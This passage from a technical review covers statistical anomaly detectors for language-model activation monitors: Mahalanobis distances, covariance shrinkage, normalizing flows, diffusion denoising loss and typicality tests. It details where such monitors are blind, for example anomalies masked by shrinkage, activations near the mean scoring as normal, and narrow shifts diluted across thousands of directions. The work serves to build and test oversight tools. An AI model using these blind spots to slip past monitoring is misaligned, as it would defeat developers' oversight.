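| Mahalanobis++ | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 50.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis with unit-length scaling | 61.1% | 56.8% |

Scaling improved the standard score on 41 of the 44 models and the relative score on 39. On 30 models, Mahalanobis++ was the best method tested. The largest improvement was on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, where recall rose from 4.5% to 55.5%. Two of the three models whose scores got worse were augreg models, whose activation vectors already varied little in length.

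Scaling also fixed a failure on plain or noisy synthetic images. These should be easy to tell from photographs, but they often produce short activations, which get normal scores without scaling. In a test on 17 types of these images, the unscaled score caught less than 90% of the images for 5 types with one model, 10 with another and 14 with a third. The scaled score caught at least 90% of every type with all three models.

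Later work suggests that unit length is a good default but not always the best choice. Janiak and colleagues divide an activation by a power of its length, *a* / ‖*a*‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the activation unchanged and β = 1 gives unit length. The best β varied widely between models and outlier sets. Across 12 image models, average recall was 62.8% without scaling, 64.0% at unit length and 64.7% when they chose β for each model using only measurements of normal data. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adjusts an activation's coordinates so that their ranked profile matches that of normal data, and this beat unit-length scaling for both the standard and the relative distance. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term for how much an activation's distances to the different classes vary, but it still got its best results by combining that term with unit-length scaling.

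### Very large coordinates in language models

Scaling activation vectors to the same length should help with language models. Most of these models rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer, so later layers depend much more on the vector's direction than on its length. But a few coordinates can be so large that they determine the length almost by themselves.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures these activations in several models. In LLaMA2-7B, they always occur in the same two coordinates out of 4,096, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values average about 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical coordinate is about 0.2 in magnitude. They appear suddenly after the second layer and stay almost constant until near the end of the network.

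The Mahalanobis distance can handle a coordinate that is large but steady, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the variance. Scaling to unit length is more of a problem. A vector containing these two values has a length of nearly 3,000, while a vector of 4,096 coordinates of magnitude 0.2 has a length of about 13. Scaling would therefore shrink the ordinary coordinates far more on a few tokens than on the rest. If a monitor recorded both kinds of token, the scaled activations would form two artificial clusters. If it recorded only tokens with the large values, scaling would divide every activation by nearly the same number and do little to correct variation in the ordinary coordinates.

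How much this matters depends on which token's activations the monitor records. In LLaMA2-13B, the large values occur only on the first token, so a monitor that uses the last token of a longer text avoids them. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they can also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

An average over all tokens always includes the first one. A value of 2,557 on one token adds about 26 to the average over 100 tokens but only 6 over 400, so the average depends on the text's length, and a monitor could flag a conversation for being unusually short. Developers can leave the affected tokens out of the average, or drop the affected coordinates from the monitor's copy of the activation. This should lose little information because the large values hardly depend on the input. Sun and colleagues found that fixing them at their averages left the model's performance almost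 unchanged. Developers have to make the change only in the monitor, because setting the values to zero inside the model made its performance collapse.

Newer designs may not remove the problem. Sun and colleagues prevented the large values by training a model with extra bias terms in its attention layers. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when small models were given a separate, protected channel for their answers, the large values reappeared inside that channel. Developers need to check for large values in the model they are monitoring.

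Evidence on scaling activations in language models is still limited. The closest test, in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), used a supervised detector that projects activations onto a direction associated with harmful requests. The direction already had unit length, and scaling the activations to unit length as well raised the F1 score by 1.2 to 1.5 points on three models. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. This result is encouraging, but the detector does not use a covariance matrix, so scaling may not improve a Mahalanobis score.

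An activation's length can also be informative. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) suppressed parts of language models' internal states while they worked on reasoning problems. Suppressing the longest states hurt accuracy much more than suppressing random ones. A monitor that uses only unit-length activations will miss a failure that changes an activation's length but not its direction. The monitor could keep this information by scaling the activation to unit length and adding the logarithm of its original length as an extra coordinate.

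### Scores that assume no shape

Developers can avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing a new activation directly with stored reference activations. The simplest score is the distance to the *k*th nearest reference activation. A large distance means that few normal activations are close by.

Nearest-neighbour distance works less well when some normal clusters are much tighter than others. Suppose neighbours are typically 0.1 apart in one cluster and 5 apart in another. An activation 1 away from the tight cluster is clearly unusual, but its nearest-neighbour distance is smaller than that of ordinary members of the loose cluster. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around an activation with the density around its neighbours. It is about 1 for ordinary members of either cluster and about 10 for the unusual activation.

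The local outlier factor did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance in Johnston and colleagues' tests, with an average AUROC of 0.846 against 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.762 against 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The Gaussian did better on images. Across Müller and Hein's 44 models, nearest-neighbour distance had an average recall of 51.1%, below both the standard Mahalanobis score and Mahalanobis++, even though it also used unit-length activations. A likely reason is that ordinary distance gives every direction the same weight, so it rates (10, 0) as more unusual than (0, 5) in the example at the start of this section.

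Both neighbour scores also require the monitor to store the reference activations and search them for every new input. Chen and colleagues used a pool of 206,000 examples. With 4,096 coordinates per example, a pool of that size contains about 844 million numbers per layer, 100 times as many as a Gaussian needs. Developers can store a random sample instead, but a rare kind of normal conversation may then have no close neighbours left and trigger false alarms.

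## Estimating covariance in thousands of dimensions

A covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional activations has 8.4 million distinct entries, and the difficulty is having enough examples to estimate them well. Small errors also matter more than usual, because the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the matrix. Computing the matrix is not an obstacle. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that a desktop processor can estimate a covariance in about 10,000 dimensions within a few minutes.

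### Fewer examples than dimensions

Suppose a developer has 200 reference activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. Once the mean is subtracted, they span at most 199 directions, so the covariance matrix has rank at most 199. The fitted variance is therefore zero in at least 3,897 directions. The matrix has no inverse, and the squared distance *D*² is undefined because it divides by the variance in each direction.

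Developers can still compute a distance with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where the data vary and ignores the rest, but the result means very little. *High dimensionality* (2019) proves that when there are at least *n* − 1 dimensions, this method puts all *n* fitting points at the same distance from the centre, whatever the data look like. With 200 examples, each has a squared distance of 199. A new activation that deviates from the centre only in the ignored directions gets a distance of zero.

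Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate worsens detection. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, on five examples of each type of user request, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect requests of other types. The AUROC was 0.850 with a covariance estimated from 60 examples. It rose to 0.989 when they kept the same fine-tuned model but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples, so the activations already contained the information needed for detection.

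Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples. This is fewer than the 768 dimensions, so these activations probably varied mainly in a small number of directions. Estimating the covariance of a general chatbot's activations may take far more data.

### Why new inputs score higher than the reference set

Having more examples than dimensions makes the covariance invertible, but it can still be badly wrong. Suppose the activations really are Gaussian and there are 10,000 reference examples. The mean squared distance of those examples is 4,096, because the covariance comes from the same data. For new normal activations, the expected value is about

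*d* × (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *d* − 2) = 4,096 × 9,999/5,902 ≈ 6,940

This follows from the theory of Hotelling's *T*², a classical test of whether two groups have the same mean. Scoring a new activation is like running the test with the reference set as one group and that activation alone as the other. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the exact distribution of *T*² for Gaussian data, and the formula above is the mean of that distribution after a small rescaling.

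The scores rise because underestimating a variance raises them more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers them. Suppose two directions each have a true variance of 1, and the developer estimates them at 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates are right on average, but these directions add 1/0.5 + 1/1.5 ≈ 2.7 to a typical new score instead of 2. Scores on the fitting data do not rise in this way because the estimate of 0.5 reflects how little those examples happened to vary.

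If the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of the fitting examples exceed it, the threshold will be about 4,260. New normal activations score around 6,940 with a standard deviation of about 200. The threshold is therefore 13 standard deviations below their average, so practically every normal conversation would raise an alarm.

| Reference examples | Mean *D*² on fitting data | Mean *D*² on new normal data |
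|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 22,700 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,940 |
| 20,000 | 4,096 | 5,150 |
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 4,460 |
| 206,000 | 4,096 | 4,180 |

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, had this problem when looking for defects in photographs of manufactured products. They set their threshold using the theoretical distribution of *D*² for a Gaussian, aiming to flag 0.3% of normal images. With a small image classifier, it flagged 99.8% of them. Adding altered copies of the images to the reference set reduced this to 13.5%, but with a larger classifier the rate was still 44.7%. Non-Gaussian activations may also have contributed.

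A separate calibration set prevents these false alarms because its scores are inflated in the same way as those of new inputs. But it does not make the monitor better at telling normal inputs from abnormal ones. Normal scores would have a standard deviation of about 90 instead of 200 if the covariance were known perfectly.

### Narrow anomalies in a large sum

The dilution problem from the previous section remains even when the covariance is known exactly. For Gaussian activations, a shift of 10 standard deviations in one direction gives an AUROC of about 0.78, with recall of about 30% at a 5% false positive rate and 12% at a 1% rate. If the covariance is estimated from 10,000 examples, recall at the 5% false positive rate drops to about 22%.

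A faint shift in many directions is much easier to detect. If an activation moves by half a standard deviation in every direction, it adds 4,096 × 0.25 = 1,024 to the total, more than 11 times the normal spread. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore best at detecting broad changes, which could include harmless ones such as a new language or document format.

A monitor can instead score an activation by its largest deviation in any single direction. With 4,096 independent Gaussian directions, a threshold of about 4.7 standard deviations would give a 1% false positive rate, and a shift of 10 standard deviations along one direction would easily exceed it. But this works only if the anomaly lines up with one of the directions being checked. The same shift spread evenly over all of them would be 10/64 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations in each.

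### Shrinkage and ridge

The usual remedy for a poor covariance estimate is to mix it with something simpler. Shrinkage replaces *S* with

*S*(α) = (1 − α) *S* + α *m* *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix, *m* is the average variance over all coordinates and α is between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest, so the matrix always has an inverse. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that chooses α from the data by minimising the expected squared error of the covariance. Their method is cheap, and *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) still uses it.

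A ridge instead adds a constant λ to every variance, giving *S* + λ*I*. For the right λ, this ranks inputs in the same order as shrinkage, so the two methods differ only in how developers choose the strength.

Talur and colleagues compared shrinkage with the plain estimate and with a diagonal covariance. The table gives AUROCs.

| Test | Examples used for covariance | Plain | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf | Diagonal |
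|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.905 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.957 |

Shrinkage helped a lot with a few dozen examples and made no difference with 1,500. The diagonal covariance did about as well as shrinkage when data were scarce, but ignoring correlations can make detection much worse. In Rippel and colleagues' best layer, a score equivalent to using the diagonal covariance had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.967 for the full covariance with shrinkage.

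Shrinkage masks anomalies in directions where normal activations vary little. Suppose the average variance is 1 and one direction has a variance of 0.001. A deviation of 0.3 in that direction is 9.5 standard deviations and adds 90 to *D*². With α = 0.1, the variance in that direction becomes about 0.101, and the same deviation adds only 0.9.

The very large coordinates in some language models make this worse. If one coordinate has a value of 2,557 on 1% of the recorded tokens and values near zero on the rest, that coordinate alone raises the average variance by about 16. With α = 0.1, shrinkage then adds 1.6 to every variance, although an ordinary coordinate might have a variance of 0.04. Developers can avoid this by scaling each coordinate to unit variance before shrinking.

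Ledoit and Wolf's choice of α also has a weakness for anomaly detection, because it minimizes expected squared error, which depends mostly on the largest variances, while the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive to the smallest. Their later nonlinear method adjusts each eigenvalue (the variance along one of the covariance matrix's principal directions) separately. *An Improvement on the Hotelling T^2 Test* (2022) applies this method to Hotelling's test and notes that, with enough data, the method is also optimal for several measures of error in the inverse covariance matrix.

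### Sharing information between classes

Shrinkage pulls the estimated covariance toward a default in which activations vary equally in all directions. If the reference set is divided into classes, such as languages or types of task, the average of the classes' covariances is a better default.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, built this into a model that allows for an unlimited number of classes. The anomaly score reflects the probability that an input belongs to a class the model has not seen before. In their full version, each class has its own covariance, drawn from a prior distribution centred on the shared covariance Σ₀. Ignoring uncertainty about the class mean, the estimate for class *k*, with *n*ₖ examples and sample covariance *S*ₖ, is

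[(ν − *d* − 1) Σ₀ + *n*ₖ *S*ₖ] / (ν − *d* − 1 + *n*ₖ)

The number ν, which the method learns from the data, controls how similar the classes are. If ν − *d* − 1 is 3,000 and a class has 1,000 examples, its covariance estimate is three-quarters the shared covariance and one-quarter the class's own. The method also averages over plausible covariances, which gives the fitted distributions heavier tails than a Gaussian.

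Linderman and colleagues proved that their score closely tracks the relative Mahalanobis distance when all classes have the same covariance and are compact, well separated and large. Their full model therefore extends the relative distance to classes with different covariances.

The extension had mixed results. With a classifier for small photographs in 10 categories, the full version had an AUROC of 0.906 on outliers resembling the normal images, compared with 0.898 for the relative distance. On ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 768 dimensions, its AUROC fell to 0.707, compared with 0.800 for the relative distance. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which the prior did not prevent.

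On ImageNet, a simpler version did better than the relative distance on the similar outliers, with an AUROC of 0.810, but worse on more obvious ones, with 0.907 against 0.926. It uses diagonal covariances plus one extra number per class, because some classes vary more than average in almost every direction.

Storing a full covariance matrix for each of 1,000 classes in 4,096 dimensions would also take about 8.4 billion distinct entries, compared with about 4.1 million for diagonal matrices. The covariance estimate for a small class comes mostly from the other classes, so the monitor may miss an input that is unusual for that class but normal for others.

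### Dropping directions

Developers can also keep only the *k* principal directions with the most variance and compute the distance from those:

*D*ₖ² = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (*u*ᵢ·(*a* − μ))² / λᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the *i*th direction and λᵢ its variance. With 256 directions and 10,000 examples, new scores are inflated by less than 3%. Dilution is also much weaker, since a shift of 10 standard deviations in one of these directions adds 100 to a total that normally varies by about 23. But the monitor cannot detect deviations in the other 3,840 directions.

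There is strong evidence that the low-variance directions in image models often contain information about anomalies, not only noise. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested whether the 512-dimensional activations of a classifier of animals and vehicles could be used to detect pictures of house numbers. A simple classifier that used only the nine highest-variance directions was 94.1% accurate, as good as with all 512, while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. But those 503 directions were better for detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.881 for the top nine and 0.939 for all 512.

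Rippel and colleagues found the same pattern in product photographs. In their best layer, dropping the directions that held the last 1% of the variance reduced the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.934, while keeping only those directions reduced it to 0.961. This may be because the top directions mostly describe ordinary differences between normal inputs.

Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate, as Rippel and colleagues' results show. With their smaller classifier and a target of 0.3% false alarms, the theoretical threshold flagged 5.8% of normal images when they kept the high-variance directions and 18.9% when they kept the low-variance ones. Although dropping the low-variance directions made the threshold more accurate, the detector performed worse.

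One compromise is to remove the ordinary variation and then model what is left. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains a small network to compress and reconstruct activations from normal medical images. It then fits a covariance to the reconstruction errors and scores each new error by its Mahalanobis distance. In one test, the ratio of outliers' squared errors to those of normal images was on average 1.64 times as large in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones.

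Across five tests, the method had an average AUROC of 0.860. Scoring the same kind of network by the unweighted length of its error gave 0.816, so weighting the directions by their variance added 0.044. Mahalanobis++, which needs class labels, scored nearly as high as the method, at 0.853.

As the previous section noted, the useful signal in some image models is not in the low-variance directions. Janiak and colleagues also found that detection could be poor even when normal inputs and outliers differed greatly on average in many directions. There is less evidence from language models, so keeping the low-variance directions is the safer default.

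### Which variances are sampling noise

Random matrix theory can help developers judge which fitted variances to trust. Suppose activations are pure noise, with the same true variance σ² in every direction. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the variances that a developer would nevertheless find in a large sample. They spread across the range from

σ²(1 − √*c*)² to σ²(1 + √*c*)², where *c* = *d*/*n*

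With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 examples, √*c* is 0.64. If every true variance is 1, the fitted variances range from 0.13 to 2.69. Normal activations appear to barely vary along a direction at the bottom of this range, so the Mahalanobis distance gives that direction almost eight times the correct weight. With 206,000 examples, the range narrows to between 0.74 and 1.30.

A direction with unusually high true variance stands out only if its variance exceeds the noise variance by more than σ²√*c* (*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, 2026). In the example with 10,000 examples, the true variance must be above 1.64. A true variance of 2 would appear as a fitted variance of about 2.82, just above the noise range, which ends at 2.69. That limit applies to fitted variances, but some papers, including *EigenShield* (2025), use it as the threshold for the true variance.

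Similarly, a direction with unusually low variance stands out if its true variance is below σ²(1 − √*c*), or 0.36 here. This may be the more useful test for an anomaly monitor, because it helps separate stable directions from those that only look stable by chance.

Published applications have focused on the top of the range. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) compresses neural networks by keeping only the directions whose variance lies above the upper edge, then retraining. This removed 81% of BERT's parameters and slightly improved its accuracy on three language tasks. But the same rule is a poor choice for a monitor, because Kamoi and Kobayashi's results show that directions that contribute nothing to a model's task can still be the best ones for detecting anomalies.

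*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Marchenko–Pastur law to monitor language models as they generate text. It collects activations from several layers over a short run of tokens, calculates the variances along the principal directions, and summarises them in 22 numbers, including how far the variances depart from the law. A small network takes these numbers over time and predicts whether the output is abnormal. The method is based on the idea that activations become more like noise when a model makes things up or processes unfamiliar material.

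On LLaMA-7B, the method had an AUROC of 0.894 for detecting made-up answers and 0.924 for telling legal questions from general ones. Its small network learns from labelled examples of both normal and abnormal text, so the method is a supervised detector, not a density model. On the legal questions, a simple score based on cosine distance reached 0.920 without such labels.

The law also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, which is doubtful for language models. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the variances inside their feed-forward layers as a power law, with the *k*th largest proportional to *k*^(−α). *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar pattern for token embeddings from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. Under a power law, the variances fall steadily, so there is no obvious noise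 level to use as σ². Ettori sets σ² to a chosen quantile of the fitted variances, which makes the cut-off partly a tuning choice, and found that values around the median gave the best trade-off between compression and accuracy.

Developers can check the variances without assuming a particular noise model by splitting the reference set in half, finding the principal directions in one half and measuring the variance along them in the other. If a direction has a variance of 0.13 in the first half and about 1 in the second, the low value was an accident of sampling. The monitor can give deviations in that direction their full weight if the variance is close to 0.13 in both halves. As with the calibration set, near-copies have to stay on the same side of the split.

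## Fitting normalizing flows and diffusion models

Even with a perfect covariance estimate, a Gaussian can only describe a cloud shaped like an ellipsoid. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first follows a standard Gaussian, and the second is the square of the first plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Normal activations lie along a U-shaped curve. A Gaussian fitted to them has its mean at (0, 1), in the empty space inside the U, so this point gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while an ordinary activation at (2, 4) gets 2.9.

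Normalizing flows and diffusion models use neural networks to learn the shape of the distribution of activations from data, so they can avoid the error of assuming the wrong shape. But a more accurate density model does not always give better anomaly scores.

### How a flow computes a density

A normalizing flow is an invertible function *f* that turns activations into outputs that follow a standard Gaussian. Most flows are stacks of coupling layers. Each coupling layer splits its input into two halves, leaves one half unchanged, and shifts and rescales the other:

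*y*₁ = *x*₁

*y*₂ = (*x*₂ + *t*(*x*₁)) × exp(*s*(*x*₁))

Small neural networks compute *t* and *s* from *x*₁. The layer is easy to reverse because *x*₁ passes through unchanged, so the networks can compute the same *t* and *s* again during the inverse pass. The next layer swaps the roles of the two halves.

To get the density of an activation, the flow uses the change-of-variables formula:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det *J*(*x*)|

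The first term is the log density of the output under the standard Gaussian. In the second term, *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *f*, and its determinant measures how much *f* expands a small region around *x*. Expansion spreads the same probability over a larger volume, so the density is higher at *x* than at *f*(*x*). For a coupling layer, the second term is the sum of the values of *s*.

One layer with *t* = −*x*₁² and *s* = log 10 is enough for the U-shaped example. It subtracts the curve and multiplies the remaining noise by 10. The ordinary activation at (2, 4) becomes (2, 0), with a log density of −1.5. The point inside the U becomes (0, 10), with a log density of −49.5, so the flow correctly gives the anomaly the lower density.

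Developers train a flow by maximum likelihood, adjusting the networks to raise the average log density of the reference set. Larger values of *s* increase the second term of the formula, but they also push the outputs away from zero, which lowers the first term. If the flow can only shift and linearly transform its input, the best fit is the ordinary Gaussian, and the score ranks activations by Mahalanobis distance.

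### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the version called flow matching, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a normal activation *z*₀ and a random Gaussian vector ε.
2. Pick a noise level *t* between 0 and 1 and mix the two: *z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *t*ε.
3. Ask a network to predict the velocity ε − *z*₀, the direction from the activation to the noise, given only *z*ₜ and *t*.
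4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error.

To generate a new activation, the model starts from noise and takes many small steps against the predicted velocity. Running the process in reverse turns an activation into noise. A developer can calculate the activation's density by adding up how much the space expands or contracts along the path, so a diffusion model is also a kind of normalizing flow.

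The denoising loss is a simpler score. The monitor mixes a new activation with noise, measures the squared error of the predicted velocity and averages over several random draws. The network has learned to denoise normal activations, so one might expect larger errors on unusual ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RLFR*, derived a link between this error and the density:

log *p*(*a*) ≥ *C*(*a*) − λ × (average squared error)

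Here λ is a positive constant. The formula gives only a lower bound, and *C*(*a*) depends on the activation, so ranking inputs by error may order them differently than ranking them by density.

Zhang and colleagues used a flow-matching model's error to train a language model rather than to monitor it. They fitted the flow-matching model to the language model's activations on good solutions to maths problems, then rewarded the language model for keeping its activations close to these. Low noise levels gave the most useful rewards. But they rescaled the errors within each answer, so we cannot tell from the results whether the error separates normal conversations from abnormal ones.

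The noise level also determines which anomalies the score can detect. Suppose normal activations are Gaussian and the network predicts velocities as well as possible. The table gives the expected increase in squared error when a deviation in one direction grows from 1 to 10 standard deviations.

| Noise level *t* | Direction with variance 1 | Direction with variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 3.9 |
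| 0.1 | 1.5 | 30 |

Moving an activation from one to ten standard deviations from the mean along a principal component raises its squared Mahalanobis distance by 99, whether that component has high or low variance. At high noise levels, a diffusion model's denoising loss responds mostly to deviations in high-variance directions, because the noise hides the smaller deviations in the others. Low-variance directions often contain useful signal, so a monitor should include low noise levels.

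### The Generative Latent Prior

The largest published model of this kind for language model activations is the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), which Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They fed web text to two Llama models and recorded one billion activations from the middle layer of each. They used every token except the start-of-document marker and modelled each token's activation separately. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 GPU.

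The GLP paper measured the quality of GLP's samples by their Fréchet distance from real activations, which compares the means and covariances of the two sets and is lower for better samples. It compared GLP with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that approximates an activation by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary. The SAE had an easier task, since it reconstructed real activations while GLP generated new ones from noise.

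| | Parameters | Llama 1B (2,048 dimensions) | Llama 8B (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of real activations | – | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| SAE | 0.1 billion / 1.0 billion | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| GLP | 0.5 billion | 0.68 | – |
| GLP | 0.9 billion | 0.61 | – |
| GLP | 1.7 billion | 0.55 | – |
| GLP | 3.3 billion / 3.4 billion | 0.53 | 5.93 |

GLP came much closer to real activations than the SAE on the small language model, but only somewhat closer on the large one. The Fréchet distance is also a weak test for a monitor, because samples from an ordinary Gaussian fitted to the same data would have nearly the right mean and covariance and so would score about as well as real activations. Luo and colleagues also plotted real and generated activations along the two directions with the most variance. The two sets became hard to tell apart, but this check leaves out thousands of other directions.

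In a more demanding test, the researchers mixed each activation with an equal share of noise, used GLP to denoise it, put the result back into the language model and measured the increase in the model's text-prediction loss. The loss rose by 0.051 with GLP and by 0.198 with the SAE. When they applied the same GLP to the chat version of Llama 8B, the loss rose by 0.086, so GLP partly carried over to a language model it had not been trained on.

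GLP's own training loss fell steadily with the amount of computation *C*, measured in arithmetic operations:

*L*(*C*) = 0.52 + 435.1 × *C*^(−0.169)

The 0.52 in the formula is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because noise destroys some information about the activation. Halving the rest of the loss takes about 60 times as much computation. For the largest run on Llama 1B, with 3.3 billion parameters and a billion activations, the formula gives a loss of about 0.76, most of which more computation cannot remove. If some kinds of normal activation are harder to denoise than others, they will get higher anomaly scores even from an ideal model.

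Lower loss also went with better results when Luo and colleagues used GLP to steer language models and to find units that respond to particular concepts. For anomaly detection, they only suggest that high loss "might similarly flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations". There does not appear to be a published test of this idea. Later work has taken the approach in other directions:

- *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) fitted GLPs to models of proteins. Single units inside one of them identified 105 of 110 biological concepts better than an SAE's features did.
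- *UniSteer* (2026) trains a flow-matching model that takes a text description as well as an activation. To classify an activation, it partly turns the activation into noise and back under each candidate description, then compares the reconstructions. This needs no new classifier for each set of labels, but someone still has to describe what to look for.

Evidence is also mixed on whether flexible models describe language-model activations better than a Gaussian does. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained a Gaussian model and a flow-matching model on 500,000 prompts. Each used a prompt's activations to predict the distribution of activations for the language model's possible answers, with each answer's activations averaged over its tokens. On a measure of how well the predictions matched real answers, the Gaussian was slightly better for prompts like those in training,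 and the flow was 2–3% better on two other sets of prompts. Averaging over tokens tends to make data more Gaussian, so a flow might have a larger advantage on single tokens.

A flow also needs far more data. The 206,000 safe conversations in Chen and colleagues' pool provide one last-token activation each, which is a tiny training set for a network with billions of parameters. Using every token would provide many more activations, but those from the same conversation are not independent, and the monitor would have to combine thousands of scores.

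### When outliers get higher densities

The main doubt about these models as monitors comes from experiments on images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. The flow assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs, by an average of 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image.

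The same thing happened with a flow trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. A flow trained on house numbers correctly gave lower densities to images of animals and vehicles, so the effect was not symmetric.

Nalisnick and colleagues then examined the two terms of the change-of-variables formula separately. The density of the outputs was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed this difference. The problem remained in a flow whose volume term was the same for every image, so dropping the volume term would not be enough to fix it. House numbers vary less than the photographs, and their average is close to the photographs' average, so they sit near the centre of the distribution. The hateful tweets in Saghir's test scored as normal for a similar reason.

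*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) gives another explanation. A coupling layer produces a high density when it can use the half of its input that it keeps to predict the half that it changes. A flow trained on pictures of clothing learns more about pictures in general than about clothing. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so the flow can also predict the pixels of a handwritten digit and give the digit a high density.

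Kirichenko and colleagues found that the flows could give one dataset high densities and another low ones when explicitly trained to do so, but ordinary maximum likelihood training did not lead them to learn the distinction. Detection improved when the researchers restricted the networks inside the coupling layers, or when they fitted flows to high-level features from an image network instead of pixels.

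That second result is encouraging for activation monitors, which also use features that a network has already learned. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) is also encouraging because tabular data, like activations, have no grid of neighbouring pixels. But *DAAIN* (2021) fitted a flow to 1,784-dimensional activations from a network that analyses street scenes, and neither unfamiliar nor deliberately altered images got lower densities than normal ones. A flow fitted to a language model's activations could fail in the same way if it learned patterns common to all text, including attacks.

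### High density and low probability

Flows trained on images of animals and vehicles assign high densities to images of house numbers, yet they never generate such images. This is possible because density is probability per unit of volume. A region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny.

In a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the point of highest density is far from nearly all samples. The log density at a point *x* is a constant minus ‖*x*‖²/2, and ‖*x*‖² averages 4,096 for a random sample. The log density is therefore about 2,048 nats (natural-log units) higher at the mean than at a typical sample, which makes the density about *e*²⁰⁴⁸ times as high. Yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 64 units from the mean, and the chance of one landing within 32 units of it is less than *e*⁻¹³⁰⁰.

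An activation at the mean would therefore be extremely abnormal but get the lowest possible anomaly score. Similarly, when Müller and Hein shrank outliers' activations to zero, the outliers all looked normal. The denoising loss has the same flaw. For this Gaussian, with an ideal network and a noise level of 0.5, the expected squared error is 8,192 for a typical activation and 4,096 for one at the mean.

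### Typicality and goodness-of-fit tests

The obvious fix is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) developed this into a typicality test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. For a batch of *M* inputs, the score is

| (1/*M*) Σᵢ −log *p*(*x*ᵢ) − *H* |

where *H* is the average of −log *p* over the training data. To set the threshold, they draw many random batches from separate normal data and find the score that only 1% of them exceed.

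Under the Gaussian above, a squared distance of 3,000 is 12 standard deviations below the mean, so the typicality test would easily flag the activation. For roughly Gaussian scores, checking both sides while keeping false alarms at 1% only raises the high-side threshold from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations.

The test is more sensitive when it averages log density over a batch of inputs. If attacks shift the average log density by half a standard deviation, a single attack is hard to notice, but the average of 100 attacks is five standard errors from the normal mean. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely abnormal. A monitor could group conversations by user account, which would help against someone who makes many similar attempts but not against a single failure.

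The test also misses anomalies whose densities are typical. The point (64, 0, 0, …, 0) passes because its squared distance is exactly 4,096, but no normal activation would have one coordinate 64 standard deviations out and all the others at exactly zero.

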